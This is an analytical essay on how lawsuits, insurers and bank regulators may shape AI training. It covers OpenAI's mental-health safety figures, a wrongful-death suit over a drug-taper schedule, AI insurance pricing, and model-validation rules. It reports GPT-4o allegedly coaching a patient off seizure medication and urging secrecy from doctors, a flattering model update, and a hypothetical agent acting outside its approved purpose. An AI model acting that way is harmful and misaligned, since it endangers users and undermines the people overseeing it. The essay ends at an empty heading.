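OpenAI also estimated that bad responses in real use had fallen by 65% in the first two categories and by about 80% in the third. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users sent messages that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people out of 800 million.

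OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the conversations and built the grader, and no outsider could rerun the test. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about what counted as a good response. The figures also do not show whether anybody was safer, because OpenAI scored the chatbot's answers and did not track what users did afterward.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. On conversations about psychosis, the October model failed 8% of the automated tests, and clinicians found 39% fewer failures than with GPT-4o. If both results were on the same scale, GPT-4o would have failed about 13% of the time (8 ÷ 0.61). But the August GPT-5, which OpenAI had claimed handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, failed 73% of the automated tests. The clinicians and the automated tests must therefore have used very different conversations or standards.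 The clinicians' figures are probably the safer guide, because training can fit a model closely to an automated grader's criteria.

Even so, the automated results show that retraining changed this behaviour a lot between versions about seven weeks apart. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. A test required for every release should affect training for longer than one round of improvement.

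### A copyright rule and an epilepsy drug

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents are suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her anti-seizure drug within weeks and at times encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the suit became public.

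The family's argument draws on OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave and which rules a user can override. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gives lower authority to its guidance against regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that because OpenAI could prevent users from overriding the copyright rule, it could also have prohibited personal instructions for stopping a prescription drug, and Wan would then not have received her schedule.

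The Wans can show that a safer design was feasible by pointing to OpenAI's own product, without training a rival model.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that a rule in the Model Spec records what the company wants, and a model may still break it. In November 2025 a German court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics, so the copyright rule did not prevent every infringement. Copyright is also easier to enforce, because a filter can compare an answer with a stored text. There is no stored list of every dangerous answer about medicines, and the same sentence may be right for one patient and deadly for another.

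A firm rule would also have drawbacks. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and many of them want to understand a leaflet or prepare for an appointment. A ban on all medical advice would deny them that help. But the Wans could propose a narrower rule, such as refusing to write a personal schedule for stopping a prescription drug without a doctor's involvement. A jury could fairly easily weigh the drawbacks of that refusal against the risk.

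OpenAI's public response may also help the family. The company says newer models are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). A safer model may already have been available in the same app when Wan asked about her drug in January 2026. By then, OpenAI had published figures in which GPT-5 handled sensitive conversations better than GPT-4o, and it was still offering both. Those tests didn't cover medicines, so the family would need to compare the two models itself on questions like hers.

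Courts often exclude evidence of repairs that a company makes after an accident, so that it isn't punished for improving its product. California's Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability claims in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Families in the state's coordinated cases may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later retraining to show that a better design was possible. Federal courts are more likely to exclude such evidence, though they may admit it if the company denies that a safer design was feasible. These limits don't apply to evidence of OpenAI's copyright rule, which was in place before Wan died.

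If courts accept the Wan argument, a developer that shows it can control one kind of output will find it harder to excuse failures to control others. A company that can stop its model from reciting a novel will have to explain why the same model will write a drug schedule. That would favour training models to follow firm rules in general, because a developer could then add a rule on medicines without a new research project. It would also give developers a reason to publish less about what their models can reliably refuse. Keeping the rules private would offer limited protection, since claimants could still ask for them in discovery.

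### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

The dates suggest that the lawsuits had some influence, at least on system-level features. OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raines sued and released them 34 days later. Five weeks would be a short time to design, test and release such a feature, so the company had probably been considering it already, and the lawsuit may only have sped up the release.

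OpenAI made other changes before *Raine* was filed, so the suit cannot have caused them. In April 2025 it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update after users complained, then said it had lacked a pre-release test for flattery and would add one. By early August it was working with more than 90 doctors on how ChatGPT should respond to distress, and it added break reminders three weeks before the suit. The October retraining therefore continued work that had begun before *Raine*. *Garcia* was already under way, though, so OpenAI could have been trying to avoid a lawsuit of its own.

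New York's companion-chatbot law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243, signed that October, took effect in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide, including referral to crisis services. California's law also requires a reminder at least every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors, that they are talking to AI and should take a break, and it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. It is arguable whether a general assistant like ChatGPT is a "companion chatbot" under these laws, but a cautious company would plan for the possibility that it is.

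These laws could explain break reminders, crisis referrals and some of the effort to identify minors. They explain much less of the October retraining, because an operator can refer people to a helpline without changing its model. The laws are also not independent of the lawsuits, since the mother in *Garcia* campaigned for California's bill. Her case may therefore have influenced OpenAI through the legislature as well as through fear of damages.

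The effect of press coverage is even harder to separate from that of the lawsuits, since The New York Times published its account of Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Character Technologies and five other companies to explain how they protect children from chatbots. The attorneys general of California and Delaware raised the deaths with OpenAI that same month. OpenAI wanted their approval for its corporate restructuring, and failing to get it could have cost the company far more than losing *Raine*.

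The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the most interesting test, because customers and claimants wanted opposite things. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after they protested. Six months later, with a dozen lawsuits in court, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good despite more protests. The removal is weak evidence that legal pressure outweighed customer demand, because OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, so the company was giving up very little. Withdrawing a popular model or accepting a large fall in use would be stronger evidence.

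Comparing developers doesn't settle whether the lawsuits caused the changes either. In December 2025, Anthropic, which was not a defendant in these cases, described its own training and testing for conversations about suicide. It may have acted because customers expected it, its staff thought it right, or it had read the complaints against OpenAI.

Internal records could separate these explanations better than public dates can. Claimants could ask for

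- the first planning documents for parental controls and age prediction, to see whether they predate 26 August 2025
- the decision to begin the October retraining, with its budget and the reasons given
- release reviews for GPT-4o, including any warnings about flattery or long conversations
- experiments showing how much use OpenAI expected to lose from each change
- messages about restoring GPT-4o in August 2025 and removing it in February 2026.

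If the records showed that staff asked for the retraining in June 2025 and managers funded it only in September, citing *Raine*, that would be good evidence that the lawsuit changed training. If managers had approved it in June with the same staff and deadline, the lawsuit probably added little. Expected losses matter too, because a company that went ahead with a safer model after its own experiments predicted fewer daily users would have given up something that ordinary customers were paying for.

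A memo in which OpenAI's lawyers advised retraining the model to reduce damages would be the most direct evidence that liability prompted the change, but attorney-client privilege would probably let the company withhold it from the other side. Engineers' plans and product managers' emails usually aren't privileged, so a trial would be more likely to reveal the commercial reasons for a change than the legal ones.

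## Whether insurers reward reliability and audit records

Unlike a court, an insurer has to price harm before it happens, usually a year at a time, so it has reason to ask how often a system fails and whether anyone could work out afterwards what happened. If insurers charged less for reliable, auditable systems, a company that switched to a more reliable model would pay lower premiums every year.

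### How a failure rate becomes a premium

An underwriter decides which customers an insurer will cover and at what price. The price starts from the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its average cost. The insurer then adds its expenses, its profit and the cost of the capital it holds for years when claims are unusually high.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an insurer covers companies whose AI agents manage customer accounts. A typical company has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million loss, so its expected loss is $20,000. The insurer adds $10,000 and charges $30,000. If one company can show that its agent fails half as often, its expected loss falls to $10,000 and its premium to $20,000. It could then pay up to $10,000 a year more for the more reliable model, and 1,000 such companies could together pay up to $10 million a year more.

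The size of the discount depends on how much the underwriter trusts the test. When evidence is limited, actuaries blend a customer's own result with the average for similar customers. If the underwriter gives the test a weight of 20%, the expected loss falls only to $18,000 and the company saves $2,000.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing some loss history with performance test scores when pricing insurance for AI agents. It argues that loss records go out of date too quickly because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. Insurers would also adjust the price for safeguards and sector, and track how much each customer uses its agents. AIUC led the report, whose authors include insurers, brokers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

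Insurers have rewarded safer practice before. According to Trout and colleagues, malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists began pooling their claims records in the 1970s to find safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s, and many people credit the project with much of the decline. But a company that rents a closed AI model can't retrain it the way an anaesthetist can change how they work.

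Car insurance is a closer precedent. American insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. Manufacturers redesign cars to score better, even though drivers buy the insurance and have no say in how cars are built. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to these ratings. Public scores for named versions of AI models might work the same way.

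### One model behind thousands of policies

The calculation above works for 1,000 companies only if their failures are independent. The insurer would then expect 20 claims a year and get more than 35 less than once in 1,000 years, so about $15 million of spare capital would be enough.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same language model, and that half of each company's risk comes from a flaw in it that makes every agent fail in one year out of 100. Each company still has about a 2% chance of a loss, and its expected loss is still $20,000. But the bad year would cost the insurer $1 billion. If investors want 10% a year for putting that much money at risk, the capital costs $100 million a year, or $100,000 per company, and the premium rises from $30,000 to $130,000.

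Improving reliability also saves a company less. A company that halves the failures specific to its own agent now saves $5,000, or 4% of its premium, whereas the company in the first example saved a third. It would save far more by moving to a model that few of the insurer's other customers use, even a somewhat less reliable one. If the developer halved the chance of the shared flaw, each company's premium would fall by the same $5,000, unless the bad year became so unlikely that the insurer stopped holding capital for it.

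Trout and colleagues report that three developers' models account for over 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no publicly described product that covers a model failure hitting many of an insurer's customers at once. They worked from public materials, and what insurers say they offer may differ from what they would pay.

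Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at the model's developer. In the example, this would lower the premium to $20,000, but the premium would no longer depend on flaws in the model. A developer that trained those flaws away would therefore not reduce its customers' premiums.

However, the exclusion would create demand for records. To rely on it, the insurer would have to show that the developer's model, rather than the customer's instructions or permissions, caused the loss. Trout and colleagues say insurers can't enforce such exclusions without suitable logs.

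Logs can also determine how much an insurer pays. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that thousands of actions by an agent might count as one event or as many. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 wrong payments of $3,000, and the policyholder must bear the first $10,000 of each event. If every payment is a separate event, the insurer pays nothing. If they are all one event, it pays $2.99 million, as long as the policy limit is high enough. A log showing that all the payments came from one faulty instruction would help the policyholder argue that they were one event.

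### Exclusions, silent cover and small limits

Insurers don't yet price most of the AI risk they carry. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of it is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI losses, according to a Wall Street Journal article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. National Law Review gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a detail in a patient's record. If the doctor misses it and the patient dies, the doctor's malpractice policy should pay, as with any ordinary malpractice claim. Coverage is less clear if the note triggers a prescription without anyone reading it. An insurer that hasn't asked about the note-taker charges careful and careless clinics the same premium.

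Insurers are now reducing this exposure. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation.
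- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, told Hinton that insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file. Some insurers have gone further than ISO, including Berkley, which has an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity". Verisk is considering another option for AI agents.

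A blanket exclusion applies equally to reliable and unreliable agents. CSIS argues that exclusions remove companies' incentive to adopt safeguards in pursuit of lower premiums. The broker Marsh has told insurers that excluding AI is a "backward step", and will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer insists on an exclusion. But exclusions may also encourage reliability by pushing companies towards specialist insurers, who are more likely to ask how the AI behaves. National Law Review expects some insurers to compete by pricing the risk that others refuse.

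A 2026 report from the think tank RAND describes an "emerging mismatch between rapid enterprise adoption of AI and the fragmented market" for insuring it. It also says that AI losses don't fit existing insurance categories, which can lead to disputes over which policy pays.

Specialist cover exists, but the limits are low. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues list limits of $50 million for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, both specialist insurers. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI reportedly couldn't buy as much cover as it might need, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). A developer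 that insures itself keeps its full incentive to avoid harm, up to the amount it could pay, but no underwriter checks its work.

The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, found that more than 90% of the businesses it surveyed thought they needed insurance against AI risks, and that over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Few seem to have bought it yet. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, the insurance consultant Joerg Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

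### What specialist insurers test

Proeve's article and a Gallagher Re report describe very different ways of deciding whom to cover. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises the Gallagher Re report.

| Insurer | What it examines | Model or deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Whether a model stays above agreed accuracy levels | Mostly the model |
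| Armilla | Evaluations of the AI system, with continuing checks on model quality | Both |
| AIUC | Thousands of simulated attacks and failures, plus an audit of the company's controls | The whole agent, and the organisation that runs it |
| Testudo | Data on past AI lawsuits | Neither directly |
| Ordinary technology insurers that add AI wording | Revenue, headcount, sector and past claims | Neither |

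Munich Re's product comes closest to pricing model behaviour. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered the cost when a company guarantees its customers a level of performance and the model falls short. The arrangement suits a model with one measurable job, such as spotting fraud, better than a general-purpose agent whose mistakes are hard to count.

AIUC certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. arc42's *AIUC-1* lists six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Accountability includes audit trails, logging and human oversight. For the certificate, the British standards company BSI audits a company's policies, processes and operational controls, and adversarial tests cover the agent's behaviour, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents and was AIUC's first public customer, needed more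 than 5,000 simulations to qualify, according to AiNews. The standard also calls for independent tests for made-up answers every three months, according to Why You Should Join, a newsletter about start-ups.

The simulations test the complete agent, including its filters. A company that fails can therefore pass next time with a stricter filter, a better model or narrower permissions, and it will probably choose the cheapest. A company whose agent scores far above the pass mark gets no extra reward from the certificate unless the insurer uses the scores to set the price.

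Why You Should Join reports that AIUC bases the price of its cover on the audit. That may be true, but no insurer in the table has published a premium that changed with a test result. Proeve has not seen a public demonstration that links a test score to the frequency and likely size of losses, and then to a price. He quotes a June 2026 Gallagher Re report concluding that current AI evaluations "were not designed for underwriting".

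Tests can at least distinguish between some developers. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results differed greatly between models of similar ability and age, apparently because of differences in safeguards. An insurer covering copyright claims could use such results to set premiums without knowing whether the differences came from training or from a filter.

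The evaluator's independence is a further problem. AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, carry out crash tests. Proeve objects that a company that both evaluates and insures an AI system isn't independent either. AIUC would suffer if agents it certified later led to large claims, although the insurer Beazley issues the policies.

There is better evidence that records affect whether a company can get cover. The broker Willis says that companies without documented AI governance now face refusals when they renew professional liability policies, according to Insurance Business' *AI adoption is outpacing governance frameworks, Willis warns*. But a company can write a governance document without changing its agent, and Edelman found that judges accepted this kind of evidence from employers.

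Insurance can also discourage companies from keeping records. Proeve writes that policyholders are reluctant to share internal data that an insurer might use against them in a dispute, and that insurers fear being sued if they find a weakness and don't act on it. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny executives cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. That would punish executives who ignored the report, but it would also give companies a reason not to record such problems.

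### What cyber insurance did for security

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. After the 2017 NotPetya attack caused losses under policies that didn't mention cyber risk, Lloyd's required insurers to state explicitly whether certain property policies covered cyber losses. By then insurers had been selling separate cyber policies for years, and they asked buyers about their security.

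Cyber insurance seems to have had a modest effect on security for many years. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at RAND examined cyber policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers priced policies simply, often by company size, and only the more sophisticated ones adjusted for security controls. In 2021, researchers at RUSI, a British security think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

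Proeve gives one reason. He recalls that companies ticked "yes" when application forms asked whether they used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began checking for themselves only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. This is a practitioner's recollection, but it fits a 2023 Marsh McLennan analysis, which compared customers' questionnaires with their claims and found that MFA helped mainly where companies used it throughout their critical systems.

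Large losses made cyber insurers more careful, and insurers may have to suffer similar losses from AI before they insist on measured failure rates. Even then, the cyber precedent suggests they would favour system-level measures, because cyber insurers asked for multi-factor authentication, which customers add to their software. There is little sign that cyber insurers persuaded software makers to write safer code.

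These checks won't transfer easily to AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that standard security controls would have done nothing in 329 and helped only partly in the other 28. Multi-factor authentication can confirm who is using an agent, but not whether a payment was within the agent's authority. She classified the incidents herself, and her company would benefit if insurers bought new kinds of evidence.

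### Losses too large for private insurers

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They warn that an event causing $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy trillions if insurers suddenly withdrew, as they did from terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001 until governments stepped in. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that the $100 billion figure is a scenario and that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of specialist cover.

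Some industry officials want the US government to pay for losses above a set amount. If the government did this for free, developers would pay nothing for the risk of the largest accidents and would have less reason to prevent them. However, private insurers might also sell more cover below that amount, which would bring more of the testing that comes with it. The government could keep the incentive by charging developers according to their risk, but it would need a way to measure that risk, which insurers don't yet have.

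Trout and colleagues also suggest that frontier developers jointly own a mutual insurer, as American nuclear operators do. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents have since declined sharply. A mutual is the most direct way for insurance to affect training, because the developer itself would hold the policy and its rivals would pay for its mistakes. But a handful of developers can't spread a $50 billion loss as dozens of nuclear operators could, so most of the benefit would have to come from the inspections. Developers might also resist showing rivals how they train their models.

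### The evidence that would settle it

Comparing premiums would be the quickest way to tell whether insurers reward a model's reliability or the safeguards around it. An agent's owner could ask an insurer for two quotes with the same logs, permissions and cover but different model versions. If the more reliable version were consistently cheaper to insure, the insurer would be rewarding reliability. If the premium changed only when the owner added logs or human approvals, the insurer would be rewarding those safeguards.

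Public filings are unlikely to show whether insurers reward reliability and audit records. Romanosky and his colleagues were able to study cyber insurance prices because US insurers file many of their forms and rates with state regulators. But specialist insurers that use Lloyd's often sell in the "surplus lines" market, which is mostly exempt from filing rates. A regulator or a large broker could instead collect anonymous data on each policy's test scores, model version, volume of use, premium and claims.

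Claims data would take longer to show whether the scores predict losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between yearly claim rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual level of statistical confidence, an insurer would need about 2,300 policies in each group for a year. A market with so little premium is unlikely to have that many policies, and by the time the claims arrived, many insured companies would have moved to newer models. Claims per million agent actions would be more informative than claims per policy, because one company may use its agent a thousand times more than another.

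## Banking and medical rules when the underlying model keeps changing

Before a bank uses a model to decide who gets a mortgage, someone who didn't build the model checks that it is sound and fit for that purpose. This check is called model validation, and it works best on software that stays the same. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, by a US specialist in model risk, describes the underlying assumption that a model given the same inputs produces the same output. If that holds, a validator can run the model on last year's applicants, compare its predictions with the loans that went bad, and expect a similar result next year.

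Frontier models are hard to validate this way. The same model drafts emails, writes code and reads loan applications, so it has no single purpose for a validator to test it against. Developers also replace their models within months, often without telling customers exactly what changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, little better than guessing, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A bank that had validated GPT-4 for some task in March would have had to discover any such change itself.

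Rules that require validation could create demand for models that change less often, or that change in ways customers can check. A developer could meet that demand through training, or just by leaving old versions running.

### How long a pinned version lasts

Version pinning, which keeps a customer on one dated version of a model, protects against unannounced changes. The developer eventually switches that version off, partly because it uses chips that could serve newer models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Some of the retirements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's published schedules show how much time customers got.

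| Model | Retirement announced | Switched off | Notice | Time on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 days | 4½ months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 days | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days | 22 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |

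Anthropic also lists the earliest date on which it might retire each current model, typically a year after release. For Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, that date was 24 November 2026. A bank's own credit formula can stay in use for several years.

Customers who rent models through a cloud company sometimes get more time before they lose access. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps a model for at least a year after launch. For models that retire after February 2026, it lets existing users continue for a few months after the normal notice period. The model's developer may charge more for those months, which makes this one of the few cases where stability is priced separately.

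Even a pinned model may answer the same question differently each time. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, put one question to an openly available model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the way servers group requests from different users slightly alters the arithmetic. After the company rewrote that part of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatability that validators want therefore depends partly on how a company runs a model, and the company can provide it without retraining.

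### Retesting a payments agent

Suppose the bill-paying agent with the $5,000 limit runs on a pinned model version that the developer will switch off in 60 days. The bank first has to find everywhere it uses that version. This can be hard because software vendors often build on another company's model, and National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* warns that a bank may not know which model a vendor's product uses.

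Then the bank has to decide what to test again. Its validators can't see inside a rented model, so they can judge only its inputs and outputs. Informa Connect, which runs conferences and training for the finance industry, has published advice to validate the whole use instead of the model alone, including the prompts, permissions, filters, human reviewers and fallbacks. For the payments agent, that might mean the following.

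- The $5,000 cap sits in the bank's own code, so the new version can't change it. An afternoon's check is enough.
- Whether the agent stops and asks about a suspicious invoice depends on the model. The bank has to run all those tests again.
- The bank needs new poisoned invoices as well as the old ones, because an attack that failed on the old version may work on its successor.
- Filters and prompts that the bank tuned to the old version's habits may no longer fit. A filter that looks for the phrase "payment approved" will miss an agent that now writes "done".
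- If the new version refers 4% of payments to a person and the old one referred 2%, the reviewers have twice as much work and may start approving without looking.

The rate of wrong payments takes the longest to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank makes a million payments a year and the old version picked the wrong payee once in 10,000 payments. The bank runs the new version alongside it without letting it move money. Over 100,000 payments, a version with the same error rate would make about 10 mistakes, and one with twice the error rate would make about 20. If the bank rejects any version that makes 16 or more, it will wrongly reject an equally good one about 5% of the time and catch one that is twice as bad about 84% of the time. Collecting 100,000 payments takes 37 days, which leaves 23 days for everything else.

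Of the 100,000 payments, staff can check only those where the two versions chose different payees, perhaps 500. This misses any mistake that both versions make, but the switch hasn't made those worse.

A small bank with 50,000 payments a year would need two years to run the same test, longer than most model versions last. It would have to rely on made-up payments or its software vendor's tests, or accept not knowing the result.

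The obstacle for a large bank is the number of applications it has to retest. Risk.net's *Risk Management* page refers to "hundreds if not thousands" of new ones. If a bank had 300 and each retest cost $10,000, retiring one model version would cost it $3 million. If each version lasted two years instead of one, the bank would save $1.5 million a year and should be willing to pay a good part of that for longer support. The developer could earn the money by keeping old servers running.

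Retesting also affects competition between developers. A bank that has just validated one model has a reason to ignore a more controllable rival, because switching would mean paying for the tests again. When the first model is retired, the bank has to pay for new tests anyway, so switching to the rival adds less cost. The developer of a more controllable model therefore probably has its best chance of winning a regulated customer when that customer's current model is retired.

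Informa Connect advises banks to test, where the contract allows it, whether their controls still work when a different model is put into the system. A bank that passes can more easily move its business to whichever developer trains the best model. It has also shown that its controls hardly depend on the model, so it may have less reason to pay extra for a better one.

### What SR 11-7 asked for and what replaced it

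In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk (the Fed's SR 11-7). Banks had entered the 2008 financial crisis with models that underestimated how losses would move together under stress, and too few people had challenged those models, according to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have independent validators review each one before use. The validators were to check whether the method made sense, compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. Validation was to be repeated after a material change. Banks were also to ask vendors for evidence of how they had developed and tested a model, and to plan for a vendor withdrawing it. These two vendor provisions would have been useful to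 a bank that rented a frontier model, provided the vendor supplied the evidence.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says that the guidance drove substantial investment by banks, particularly in regular validation cycles, documentation and organizational structures. Although the agencies called it guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, concluded that it was legally a rule.

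On 17 April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the earlier guidance with new guidance, which the Fed numbered SR 26-2 and the OCC numbered Bulletin 2026-13. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because, the OCC explained, these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so their rapid change became a reason not to apply the validation guidance to them.

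| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those that apply mathematical theories | Only complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
| Banks that should find it most relevant | Total assets of $1 billion or more | Total assets over $30 billion |
| Who validates | Detailed expectations on separate reporting lines, pay and authority | Quality depends on the rigour of the review more than on the organization chart |
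| Detail on methods | Specific procedures for backtesting, benchmarking and checking code | Short principles |
| If a bank doesn't follow it | Examiners could criticise the bank | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The agencies kept their power to act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor management of model risk. They also expect banks to control generative AI through their general risk management, and said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. They wrote that the principles still apply when a bank can't validate a supplier's model or get the information it asks for. This is realistic about closed models, but it also means that a developer can refuse to share information and still make the sale.

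An American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 suited predictable statistical models and that forcing language models into it was slowing careful banks down. But it objects that the agencies removed the guidance without replacing it, while examiners would still ask banks how they test their agents. Banks then have to guess what will satisfy examiners, which makes it hard to write a specification that a developer could train for.

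In a joint paper, the Alliance for Innovative Regulation and Google Cloud had recommended that financial firms keep using established model risk frameworks to manage the new risks of generative AI. This suggests that at least one frontier developer didn't see validation as a threat to its sales. A familiar process can make a cautious bank more comfortable about buying, and a vendor may prefer it to new rules written for AI.

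### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework for its examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC told banks they needn't assess themselves against it. The agency wrote its text with the help of AI. The text groups 16 components under six headings and will change as the technology does.

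Several components deal directly with models that keep changing.

- On testing, the methods include deliberate attacks by people trying to break the system, and the use of one language model to grade another's answers. Steptoe notes that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, new prompts or a vendor's modifications can change its behaviour.
- On vendors, examiners may look at notice of model changes, reports of incidents, access to the provider and dependence on a few suppliers. A bank that outsources its AI generally stays accountable for the risks.
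- On documentation and auditability, National Law Review lists inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals and system changes among the records a bank may need to reconstruct what an agent did.
- On monitoring, Morrison Foerster reports that banks may track rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

A developer could satisfy most of this with better notices and records, but one suggestion goes further. Mayer Brown says a bank may treat an agent's action outside its approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose the payments agent, which may only pay bills, notices a duplicate charge and gets the customer a refund. The agent would do well on an accuracy test, but an examiner using this idea would count a failure. This is a demand for controllability rather than ability, and a smarter model might do worse on it.

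The framework also sorts uses into four risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall into the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting into the next, so a bank can reduce scrutiny by giving the final decision to a person. The tier also depends on provenance, including whether the bank built the model or relies on a third party. The OCC sets no formula, but a bank that runs a model on its own servers might find it easier to defend a lower tier.

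Examiners "may" apply all of these considerations, and nobody can yet know how strictly they will do so. Even so, banks could use them in negotiations with vendors. National Law Review points out that existing vendors may change the model inside a product under a contract that never mentions AI, and suggests adding terms on material changes. A bank has a better argument for such terms if it can show the vendor an examiner's question than if it cites only its own lawyers' concerns.

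### Britain's stricter definition

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has kept closer to the older American approach. Its supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. A named senior manager must be accountable for the whole framework.

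SS1/23's definition of a model matters more for generative AI. It includes methods whose output is qualitative, so a system that writes an assessment of a borrower can count as a model. The American guidance now covers only complex methods that produce "quantitative estimates" and expressly excludes generative AI. A bank with offices in both countries might therefore have to validate a language model in London that its New York office can treat as ordinary software. It could validate the model once for the whole group, which would spread the British standard, or keep it out of formal British uses. SS1/23 sets no minimum score, and a validator can accept a weak model with tighter limits on its use. SS1/23 therefore probably affects training as indirectly as SR 11-7 did.

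### What the banks did

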